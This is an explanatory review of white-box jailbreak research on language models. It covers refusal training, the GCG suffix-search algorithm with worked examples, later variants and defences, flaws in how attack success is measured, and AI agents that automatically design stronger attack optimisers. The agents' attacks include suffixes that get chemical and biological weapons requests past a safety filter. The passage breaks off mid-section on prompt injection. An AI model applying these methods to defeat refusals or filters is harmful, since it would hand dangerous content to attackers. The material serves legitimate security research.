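# Can white-box jailbreak attacks on language models be automated, and how much risk does that add?

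## What is a white-box jailbreak, and what would it mean to automate one?

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), which it learned to do from a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text explains how to make bombs or attack computers, and a model with no further training may repeat it to anyone who asks. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model produce content its safeguards are meant to block.

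A white-box jailbreak needs access to a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), or to the gradients and internal activations that anyone with the weights can compute. Machine-learning researchers developed the first such attacks. If software can now do that work, many more people might be able to carry them out. The added danger depends on which part of the work is automated, and on whether the result gives attackers anything they couldn't get more easily another way.

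### Refusal training and filters

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes the two common methods of refusal training, both of which rely on comparing responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization drops the second model. Each training example contains a request, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with a reference model as the baseline. In safety training, the preferred response is a refusal and the dispreferred one is a harmful answer.

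Neither method sets out to delete what the model knows. Training makes the harmful answer less likely, and a jailbreak makes it likely again.

Many developers add external filters, which are programs separate from the model. A filter can inspect a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls these pre-model and post-model guards. Filters run on whatever computer hosts the model, so someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave them out, and refusal training is then the only obstacle.

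### What the attacker has to hold

A white-box attacker has access to the target model's weights. Anyone with a suitable computer can attack an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, in this way because the weights are free to download. For a proprietary model, only the company's own staff or someone who has stolen the weights could do so.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a chatbot can. Some services also return the probability of each token. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes attacks that use those probabilities as "gray-box", while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko count them as black-box. Black-box seems the better label, since the probabilities are part of the output. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an intermediate case in which the attacker has no access to the target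 but has the public base model from which it was built.

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on one model, the surrogate, and then uses it on another, the target. This requires white-box access to the surrogate but only black-box access to the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the gradient-based version, in which the surrogate's gradients guide the search for a prompt that is then sent to the target. The claim that white-box attacks work on commercial chatbots is true only in this sense, and transfer can fail even when the attack works perfectly on the surrogate.

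### Three kinds of white-box attack

One kind of white-box jailbreak searches for an input. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would change another, in this case how changing the prompt would change the probability of a chosen output. A program can use gradients to guess which token replacements might help, try them, keep the best and repeat. The result is often an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (frequently gibberish) added to the end of the request. Most attacks of this kind derive from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appeared in 2023. They add text to the prompt and leave the model unchanged.

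Another kind of attack alters the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. Refusal depends heavily on a single direction among those numbers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko recount that earlier researchers found that removing this direction effectively disables refusal, so the attacker's request needs no special wording.

The remaining kind alters the model's weights. Fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training, can undo safety training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from models, and found that they could undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Pruning, in which the attacker sets the weights of selected neurons to zero, requires no training. According to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, a few thousand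 neurons carry much of a model's refusal behaviour, and removing them barely affects its general abilities. Their remedy, which retrains the model to spread refusal more widely, cut the success of some attacks by up to 90 percent. However, they left adversarial fine-tuning out of scope, and an attacker who holds the weights can still use it.

Che and colleagues group attacks on activations and weights together as "model tampering". The grouping matters when an attacker wants to target somebody else's chatbot, because a suffix is text that the attacker can paste in, while changes to the weights of a downloaded model affect only the attacker's copy. However, some companies let customers fine-tune a proprietary model through an online service. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which as few as ten training examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI never released.

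### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack is judged to have worked. The judge can be a person, a simple rule, or another language model, and the choice of judge can greatly change the ASR.

Suppose an attack produces ten responses to ten harmful requests, and two judges assess them. The first is a rule that counts a response as a success unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. The second is a person using the five-level scale that human labellers used in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), where level 3 and above counts as harmful.

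| What the model did | Responses | Successes, phrase rule | Successes, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused outright (level 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Seemed to engage, but steered away (level 2) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Helped in part, with caveats (level 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complied, with reservations (level 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complied fully (level 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ASR** | **10** | **60%** | **30%** |

One rate is double the other, although both describe the same ten responses from the same model under the same attack. Even at the lower rate, the three answers counted as harmful may not have been useful to a criminal, because Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to score the model's willingness to comply, not the accuracy of its answers. Malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful.

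Real gaps can be far wider. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million completions from one small Qwen model more than once. The success rate per completion was 4.4 percent on one scoring and 0.3 percent on another.

Judges also make plain mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues compared four automated judges with human labels and found them, on average, only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. People labelled only the responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the comparison left out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The finding therefore applies to doubtful cases, but those cases decide whether a new attack looks better than an old one.

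Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the problem in a formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Then the ASR a researcher should expect to see is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures, so the reported ASR is 0.46. On the second, those figures are 90 and 30 percent, so the reported ASR is 0.60. The first system looks clearly safer only because the judge makes different errors on the two systems.

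An attack success rate can be decent evidence that one model is easier to jailbreak than another, even when it is poor evidence of how often an attack truly works. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge across 79 models. The two judges disagreed about how often attacks succeeded but ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

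The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG on the same Llama model. GCG got one response per request, while Huang and colleagues' method got 392 and needed only one to succeed. With 392 attempts, a request that works one time in a hundred will succeed at least once about 98 percent of the time. The choice of requests can also distort the success rate. One published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids.

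### Four things that could be automatic

"Automated" could describe any of four tasks.

1. Running a known attack. Working code exists, and a program applies it to new requests or a new model without anyone steering.
2. Rebuilding an attack from its paper. There is a description but no usable code, and someone or something has to write code that matches the published results.
3. Improving an attack or inventing one.
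4. Delivering an attack to a target worth attacking, which means a system able to give the attacker something they lack, with whatever filters and monitoring surround it.

Running an attack is the easiest of the four tasks to automate, because a gradient search is already a computer program that picks the tokens. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks, only some of them white-box, against 65 models with suppressed biology knowledge and nine others with various kinds of safety tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering threats, with a systematic sweep over the settings for each pairing of model and attack. Work on this scale would be impractical if every run needed an expert's attention. But both studies used methods that experts had already devised and coded, so they provide no evidence about whether the other three tasks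 can be automated.

Rebuilding a published attack is harder because papers omit details. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) are frequently ambiguous and that the code released with a paper often omits the calculation. A rebuilt attack might therefore miss the published ASR despite being faithful, or match it only because successes were counted differently. Even if the copy is exact, developers may have trained their models against the attack since it was published.

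An automated improver needs a score to optimize, and the natural choice is ASR, but the search can then raise ASR by exploiting the judge's errors. One attack in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, a variant of GCG, uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. On its outputs from one Llama model, a separate judge called JailJudge distinguished harmful from harmless responses slightly worse than chance (0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.64 for ordinary GCG. Across the attacks tracked in the study, human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the optimization went on. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) had people check attack results and found that automated judges overstated ASR by up to 213 percent, which makes the reported rate roughly three times the true one.

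Delivery depends on things outside the attack. Limbach and colleagues point out that gradient-based attacks cannot run directly on closed models, which include the most capable ones, and that their results generally transfer poorly. Filters are a further obstacle because the gradients don't account for them, and repeated attempts may alert the provider. Limbach and colleagues were presenting a rival black-box attack, so they had a reason to emphasize these weaknesses, but at least the access problem isn't in dispute. A person who happens on a working prompt by hand needs only a chat window to use it, so delivery can also succeed when no other step is automated.

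Mansour Bahar and Wazan claimed in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024) that white-box jailbreaks "can be automated and highly rewarding." They based this on scores that three language models gave published attacks using standard security checklists. They reviewed the scores but did not run the attacks. The checklist behind the quoted phrase has a single yes-or-no entry for automation, so a "yes" does not show which of the four tasks can be automated. Direct experiments followed in 2025 and 2026. Those by Che and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues are mainly evidence about running known attacks. In others, researchers had AI agents try to rebuild and improve attacks.

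## How does a gradient-based attack run, and what is left for a person to do?

Until 2023, most jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote by hand, often around a fictional scenario. Automatic search worked well against image classifiers but badly against language models, because text comes in separate tokens. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got round this problem with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that builds an adversarial suffix by swapping one token at a time.

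### The number the search tries to lower

GCG needs a number that shows whether one suffix is better than another. The attacker chooses a target text, usually the opening of an answer that agrees to the request, and the program computes the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, and "prompt" means the rest of the model's input, including the harmful request and any instructions and markers the chat software adds around it. The target text is made up of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and p is the probability the model assigns to token tᵢ given the prompt, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. The sum runs over every token in the target, and the logarithm is natural.

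Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so L(x) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly the target text. Suppose the target has two tokens and, with the current suffix, the model assigns a probability of 10 percent to the first token and 20 percent to the second, given the first. The probability of both is 2 percent, so the loss is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. A better suffix might raise the probability to 8 percent, which would lower the loss to about 2.5. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin with the target text.

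For this calculation, the program feeds the model the target text and reads off the probabilities, without having the model generate any text. This is quick and lets the program compute gradients.

Zou and colleagues chose a target in which the model opens by agreeing and restating the request, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will probably continue. They considered using a complete harmful answer as the target, but that would demand one particular wording when many would do, and it would tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the first token would not be specific enough, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make a cheerful first word more likely.

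### One step of GCG, with invented numbers

For each position in the suffix, imagine a list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. The entry for the token now in that position is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if each entry rose slightly, so a strongly negative value marks a token that may be worth trying. One step then goes as follows:

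1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative values.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token substitutions from the shortlists, and compute the true loss for each.
4. Keep the substitution with the lowest true loss, and repeat from the new suffix.

The shortlist saves a great deal of work because 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow about 640,000 substitutions at every step, far too many to test.

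The program must test the shortlisted substitutions because the gradient gives a straight-line estimate based on the slope at the current suffix, and the actual change in loss from swapping a token can differ from that estimate. For example, a suffix might have two positions and a vocabulary of four abstract tokens, A, B, C and D. The current suffix is "A A", and its loss is 3.9. The program shortlists two tokens for each position, which gives four substitutions, few enough to test them all.

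| Substitution | Loss predicted from the gradient | True loss | Chance of the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A A) | – | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| Position 1 becomes B | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| Position 1 becomes C | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| Position 2 becomes C | 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.0% |
| Position 2 becomes D | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.2% |

Putting B in position 1 raises the true loss, even though it looked like by far the best choice based on the gradient. Putting C in position 2 gives the lowest true loss, so the suffix becomes "A C" and the program computes new gradients. B might still turn out to be useful in position 1, because each token's effect depends on its neighbours.

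An earlier method called AutoPrompt also used gradients to shortlist tokens and then tested them, but it picked one position in advance and considered substitutions only there, while GCG considers every position at once. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the Vicuna model output 100 specific strings word for word, GCG succeeded on 88 percent of them and AutoPrompt on 25 percent. In a separate test with 100 harmful requests, they counted 99 successes for GCG.

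GCG can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. The program adds up the losses for several requests and includes another request whenever the suffix succeeds on the current ones. It can also add up losses across several models. Zou and colleagues used this version for transfer attacks on commercial chatbots.

### Why a low loss can come with a useless answer

The loss covers only the target text, not what the model writes after it. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that repeat the agreeable opening and then refuse, and others that continue with text barely related to the request.

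Here is another invented example of how this can mislead the search. Suffix P makes the target opening 90 percent likely, but the model then refuses in 80 percent of those cases. Suffix Q makes the opening only 40 percent likely, but the model goes on to give a harmful answer in 75 percent of those cases. GCG keeps P because its loss is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for Q. But P leads to a harmful answer through the target opening only 18 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Q.

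The attack in *PrisonBreak* (2024) uses gradients to choose at most 25 bits to flip in a model's stored weights, and it uses no suffix. When the attack used only the standard objective, an affirmative opening, the answers often fell short. *PrisonBreak* attributes this to the objective ignoring the harmful content itself, so it adds that content to the target. If the same problem appears when the attacker edits weights, a better token search is unlikely to fix it.

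The loss can also be high when the model would comply. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NonTextual Target Attack* that Llama 3 usually opens its answers with a different word than GCG's standard target does. GCG then takes many steps to force a phrase the model rarely uses, when a more natural opening might have led to the same harmful answer. (This is not the Huang team whose 392-attempt comparison Chouldechova and colleagues criticized.)

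### What later methods changed

Computing the true loss of each candidate takes most of GCG's time, so several later methods are designed to use fewer candidates or fewer steps. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a number of them. Momentum-GCG is meant to steady the search from one step to the next, and MAGIC updates several positions at a time. AdvPrompter shifts computation to training a second language model, which then writes the suffixes. When Huang and colleagues included the training time, AdvPrompter took 30.3 hours, compared with 42.8 for GCG.

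Another group of methods uses a continuous relaxation, in which each position holds a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The program adjusts the blend smoothly by following the gradient, instead of jumping between tokens. It must then round each blend to a real token, and the rounded suffix may not work even if the blend did. In tests by Zou and colleagues, two early relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, produced none of the exact strings requested. COLD-Attack, a later method, adds random noise as it follows the gradient and scores the suffix for fluency as well as effect. It needed 2.7 hours for 100 steps per request in timings by Huang and colleagues.

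A search that always takes the best available substitution can also get stuck at a local optimum. In the toy example, this would be a suffix that gets worse if the program changes either token alone but improves if it changes both. Tan and colleagues tried to fix this with T-GCG, which uses simulated annealing. It chooses substitutions at random, favouring the promising ones, and sometimes accepts a suffix with a slightly higher loss because that may lead to a better one.

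T-GCG's gain over ordinary GCG was modest and depended on how success was judged. On a small Llama model, its attack success rate (ASR) was 73.6 percent under a rule that checks for refusal phrases, compared with 68.7 percent for GCG. With GPT-4o as the judge, T-GCG scored 37.8 percent and GCG 39.9, a difference well within random variation. A second T-GCG setting, which explored more widely, did worse than GCG on both measures. Tan and colleagues took the gain under the phrase rule to mean that responses had moved closer to the target text. If so, T-GCG lowered the loss further without producing harmful answers more often.

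The remaining methods change the target. AdvPrefix selects openings that the model is already fairly likely to use, then keeps them fixed. Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack, the method of Xiu and colleagues, picks a new target each round. It samples several answers from the model under attack, scores them for qualities such as harmfulness and relevance, and uses the highest-scoring one. As the suffix improves, the model's answers become more harmful, and the program can use a target closer to what the model already writes.

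People designed all of these changes, although AI agents have since tried to design optimisers of their own.

### GCG re-tested in 2025

Tan and colleagues also ran ordinary GCG on three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, which came from the original GCG work, and had GPT-4o write a second set about coding. They ran each attack ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

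| Model | Requests | ASR, refusal-phrase rule | ASR, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | – | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the phrase rule gave an attack success rate for Qwen 1.5 times as high as the one GPT-4o gave as a judge. The rule dates from the original GCG work, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reprints its list of about 30 phrases. The rule counts a refusal as a successful attack if it uses none of the listed phrases, and counts a fully compliant answer as a failed attack if it includes the word "illegal". Judging by the results of Tan and colleagues, false successes are far more common than false failures.

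Tan and colleagues concluded that larger models resist GCG better, and suggested that this is because their optimization landscape is more complicated. Three models can't establish that, because they came from different developers with different safety training, and only GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. Tan and colleagues also kept the runs fairly small to save computation, so a larger attack might succeed more than 4 percent of the time. But 4 percent is still far below the 99 successes in 100 that Zou and colleagues counted on Vicuna in 2023.

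The finding about coding requests is also harder to interpret for the two small models, which may have been willing to write some of the code without a suffix. Tan and colleagues report that requests without a suffix almost never succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, but they give no such baseline for the small models.

### UJA, an attack with no target text

Huang and colleagues removed the target text. They first called their attack UJA, for untargeted jailbreak attack, and later renamed it NonTextual Target Attack. It searches for a prompt p that maximizes S(L(p)), where L(p) is now the model's answer, not a loss, and S is a safety classifier's estimate of how likely the answer is to be unsafe.

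A program can't follow a gradient directly from S back to the prompt, because the gradient breaks where the model's probabilities are turned into tokens. UJA therefore alternates between two smaller problems. First, it uses the classifier's gradients to push a numerical version of the model's current answer towards "unsafe", with a penalty for straying too far from the original meaning. Then it adjusts the suffix so that the model's output moves towards the altered answer. It turns the suffix back into tokens, gets a new answer and repeats the process. Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in turn also solves the original one, but the proof assumes that text can vary continuously. The proof makes the method plausible, but experiments are needed to show that it works on real text.

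In the retitled version of the paper, UJA achieved an average ASR of 96.8 percent on AdvBench after at most 100 steps per request, across five open-weight models and two automated judges. With the same number of steps, the best rival that also adds a 20-token suffix averaged 53.6 percent. ECLIPSE, a black-box attack with no such limit on length, averaged 62.8 percent. When the suffix attacks ran with their default settings, the best of them, AdvPrefix, reached 73.8 percent, which cuts UJA's lead over them from 43 percentage points to 23.

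The 100-step comparison put GCG at a particular disadvantage. Appendices that still use the name UJA list 16 candidates per step for GCG, compared with 100 in the low-compute runs of Tan and colleagues. These appendices also list a slightly different set of target models, so they may not describe the same runs.

Huang and colleagues give the total time for each attack on Llama 3 but not the time per successful jailbreak. Readers can calculate this by assuming that the totals cover the test set of 100 requests.

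| Attack on Llama 3 | Hours | Average ASR | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UJA | 4.8 | 96.0% | 3 |
| COLD-Attack, 100 steps | 2.7 | 43.0% | 4 |
| COLD-Attack, 300 steps | 8.1 | 52.5% | 9 |
| AdvPrompter | 30.3 | 52.5% | 35 |
| GCG | 42.8 | 31.5% | 82 |

UJA is far more efficient than GCG on this measure but only slightly more efficient than the short run of COLD-Attack. It improves on COLD-Attack mainly by succeeding on requests where COLD-Attack fails, and tripling COLD-Attack's steps closed little of that gap.

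How many of UJA's successes count as real depends on the judge. One of the two judges, GPTFuzzer, is the classifier that guided the search. The other played no part in the search and still put UJA's success rate on Llama 3 at 97 percent, so UJA wasn't simply exploiting the quirks of one classifier. But when Huang and colleagues had three large language models judge the same attack, the rates were 82 percent (GPT-4o), 64 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 56 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). GCG did slightly better with these judges than with the classifiers, averaging 38 percent, so UJA's lead over GCG on Llama 3 shrank from about 65 points to 29.

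Even the lower figures may be too high. According to the UJA appendices, the large models rated answers from 1 to 5, and any score above half the maximum, meaning 3 or higher, counted as harmful. The judge's instructions describe a 3 as partial engagement that is "not overtly inappropriate". UJA is probably a much stronger attack than GCG at 100 steps, but 96.8 percent is a poor estimate of how often it would produce something a criminal could use.

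### Why odd-looking suffixes are easy to filter

Nothing in the token-forcing loss rewards readable text, so GCG's suffixes often look like gibberish. An ordinary language model can detect this by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁) )

Here w₁ to w_N are the N tokens of the user's message. Perplexity is calculated in almost the same way as the token-forcing loss, but on the user's message instead of the reply the attacker wants. A perplexity of 1,000 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a random pick from 1,000 equally likely tokens. The UJA appendices describe a filter that measures perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and rejects any message that scores above 1,000.

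Even this crude filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 24 to 5 percent, and AdvPrefix's from 17 to 5. It had no effect on COLD-Attack or UJA, whose success rates stayed at 42 and 97 percent. Some designers were already aiming for readability. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes AutoDAN, another gradient-based method, as balancing readable suffixes against effectiveness. A perplexity filter therefore protects well against plain GCG but very little against attacks whose suffixes resemble normal writing.

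Rewording the prompt worked better against UJA. When GPT-4 paraphrased each prompt before it reached Llama 3, UJA's success rate fell from 97 to 61 percent. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to the prompt, reduced the rate only to 79 percent. An attack can evidently depend on exact wording even when the wording looks ordinary.

### What a person still decides

Once GCG is running, nobody has to choose a token or read a gradient. The human decisions come before and after the search:

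- Which model to attack. The attacker needs enough computing power to run it. Huang and colleagues used a server with Nvidia RTX A6000 cards, which are made for workstations.
- What target text to aim for. This can be routine, since the same agreeable opening fits most requests, but as Llama 3 shows, a standard opening may suit a model badly.
- How to format the prompt. The search has to include the instructions and markers that the chat software adds, because the program optimizes the suffix for that exact context.
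- How much computation to spend, which depends on the length of the suffix, the number of steps and the number of candidates per step.
- When to stop. By default, GCG and AdvPrefix stop early once refusal keywords are gone from the answer, so a search can end with an answer that is no use to anyone.
- Who or what judges the result.

Xiu and colleagues tried to remove most of these decisions. Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack finds its own targets, samples more answers if none is harmful enough, adjusts its step sizes and schedule when progress stalls, and lengthens the suffix if that doesn't help. Their software takes only a model and a list of harmful requests as input. They call the method "parameter-free", meaning users don't have to tune it for each model or request. It still uses thresholds, but Xiu and colleagues fixed them in advance for all users.

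One paper reports a 100 percent attack success rate on 40 open-weight models from 12 families, using 100 AdvBench requests and an average of about 137 steps. This is good evidence that one fixed program can run on many models without an expert adjusting it. It is much weaker evidence that the answers were harmful, because the scorer used to judge success measured largely the same qualities as the scorer used to choose the targets. Anyone who wanted to use the answers would still have to check whether they were correct.

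Someone also has to notice when the measurement stops working. GPT-OSS-20B rarely uses stock refusal phrases while it reasons, so the phrase rule was useless for judging it. Tan and colleagues noticed this and used only GPT-4o to judge that model. An unattended program using the phrase rule could have kept recording failed attacks as successes.

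## Can AI agents improve white-box attacks without an expert?

GCG automates the search for a suffix, but people wrote GCG and the later search programs. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents can do some of that work. An agent is a language model that can write code, run it, look at the results and decide what to try next. So far, agents have improved attacks substantially when people gave them a large collection of working attacks and a clear score to optimize.

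### An early test on image classifiers

The first large test involved programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the program mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defences against such images, but more than thirty peer-reviewed ones failed when other researchers attacked them carefully. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could carry out such attacks on 75 defences. Of these, 51 came from real research code, and 24 came from a Google self-study course that had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse.

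The agent received the code for a defence and 1,000 images to alter. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level.

| Model running the agent | Research code broken (of 51) | Exercises broken (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

Many of the failures on research code came from ordinary software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, largely because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

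Even these scores depended on expert help. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent for the task that works through the same four steps as a human attacker. Running it cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### How Claudini works

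Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, moved the question to language models. They published the first version in March 2026 and later revised it, adding more agents and new measurements. (They cite AutoAdvExBench as showing 21 percent success on real defences and 75 percent on exercises, but no single model achieved both.)

Claudini uses autoresearch, a loop in which an AI agent proposes, codes and tests methods, then builds on the results. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already used such a loop to improve code for training language models. Panfilov and colleagues gave their agent 33 published attack methods, dating from 2019 to 2026, along with their results. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6 on a computing cluster. Each time round the loop, the agent:

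1. reads the existing methods, their results and its own log;
2. designs a new search program and writes the code;
3. submits a job to test the program;
4. records the idea and what to try next.

A single command keeps this cycle going. The agent writes programs that, like GCG, search for suffixes, and never writes a jailbreak itself. The agent in *AutoRISE* (2026) instead edits a program that composes jailbreak prompts.

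Every method gets the same suffix length and the same computation, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a model performs). Without the limit on computation, an agent could lower the loss just by running its program longer. Panfilov and colleagues then test the finished methods on targets the agent never saw, and sometimes on models it never used.

They also stripped the published methods of features designed specifically for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusal words. This makes the comparison between search programs fairer, but the rankings don't show how useful each attack is in its original form. COLD-Attack, for example, came last after losing two of the three terms in its score.

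### Better on average, but not on every model

In one set of experiments, the agent had to use a 15-token suffix to make models output ten random tokens. Because the tokens were random, a program couldn't succeed by exploiting what the model would naturally say. The agent ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B, then on Gemma-7B.

For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to tune the settings of 25 published methods, with 100 trials for each. I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, gave the best result. The table shows the token-forcing loss on held-out targets, where lower is better. The agent never used Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B during development.

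| Model attacked | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | Claude's version 53 | Claude's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

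The pseudocode in *Claudini* averages the loss over the target tokens. On that basis, a loss of 0.27 means the model typically gives each target token a probability of about 76 percent. GCG's loss of 7.62 corresponds to about 0.05 percent.

The result on Llama-3-8B is the best evidence that the agent found something general, since it had never worked on that model. But on Llama-2-7B, which the agent had used for 44 experiments, both of its methods did slightly worse than plain GCG and clearly worse than tuned GCG. On Gemma-2-2B, the published method ADC scored 0.27 with its default settings, better than every agent-designed method Panfilov and colleagues tested there. An attacker targeting one particular model might therefore do better with an older method.

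The table also shows that researchers' own later methods did not always improve on GCG. T-GCG, which Tan and colleagues designed to escape local optima, averaged a loss of 9.95, more than twice that of the original GCG. Tuning alone cut GCG's average loss by about a quarter. Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers who propose a new attack to compare it with tuned versions of older ones, because comparing it with default settings can make a small idea look like a large advance.

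### Getting harmful requests past a safety filter

The other set of experiments targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed as a filter. A developer gives it a written policy and a message, and it reasons about the message before labelling it safe or unsafe. Panfilov and colleagues chose a target text that makes the model skip its reasoning and give the "safe" label.

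The agent developed its methods on one harmful request. Panfilov and colleagues then tested them on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the revised version of *Claudini*, the best agent-designed method achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 80 percent (32 requests), compared with 47.5 percent (19 requests) for the best earlier method.

The size of the lead is uncertain because there were so few requests. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 13 to 52 percentage points. The 80 percent is also probably slightly too high, because it is the best score among several agent-designed methods. The best earlier method's score is probably slightly too high for the same reason.

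The figures also changed considerably between versions of the paper. In March, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40 percent for the best agent-designed method and no more than 10 percent for earlier ones. An appendix to the revised version still gives 40 percent for a method that scores 75 percent in the main results. If both figures are for the same method, the difference must come from how Panfilov and colleagues ran or scored the test. The agent still leads in the revised version, but by a factor of about 1.7 instead of at least four.

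In this test, an attack succeeded if the filter labelled a harmful request as safe, and no model had to answer the request. Panfilov and colleagues point out that an attacker may already have a jailbreak for the model behind the filter. However, both attacks would have to work in the same message, and the odd tokens in the suffix might interfere with that jailbreak. Each request also needed its own suffix, so the agent found a better way to build jailbreaks, not a universal jailbreak.

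### Prompt injection against a hardened model

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama with extra training to resist this. Panfilov and colleagues gave it 50 harmless instructions, each with a document that contained an order to print "Hacked" and a suffix after that order.

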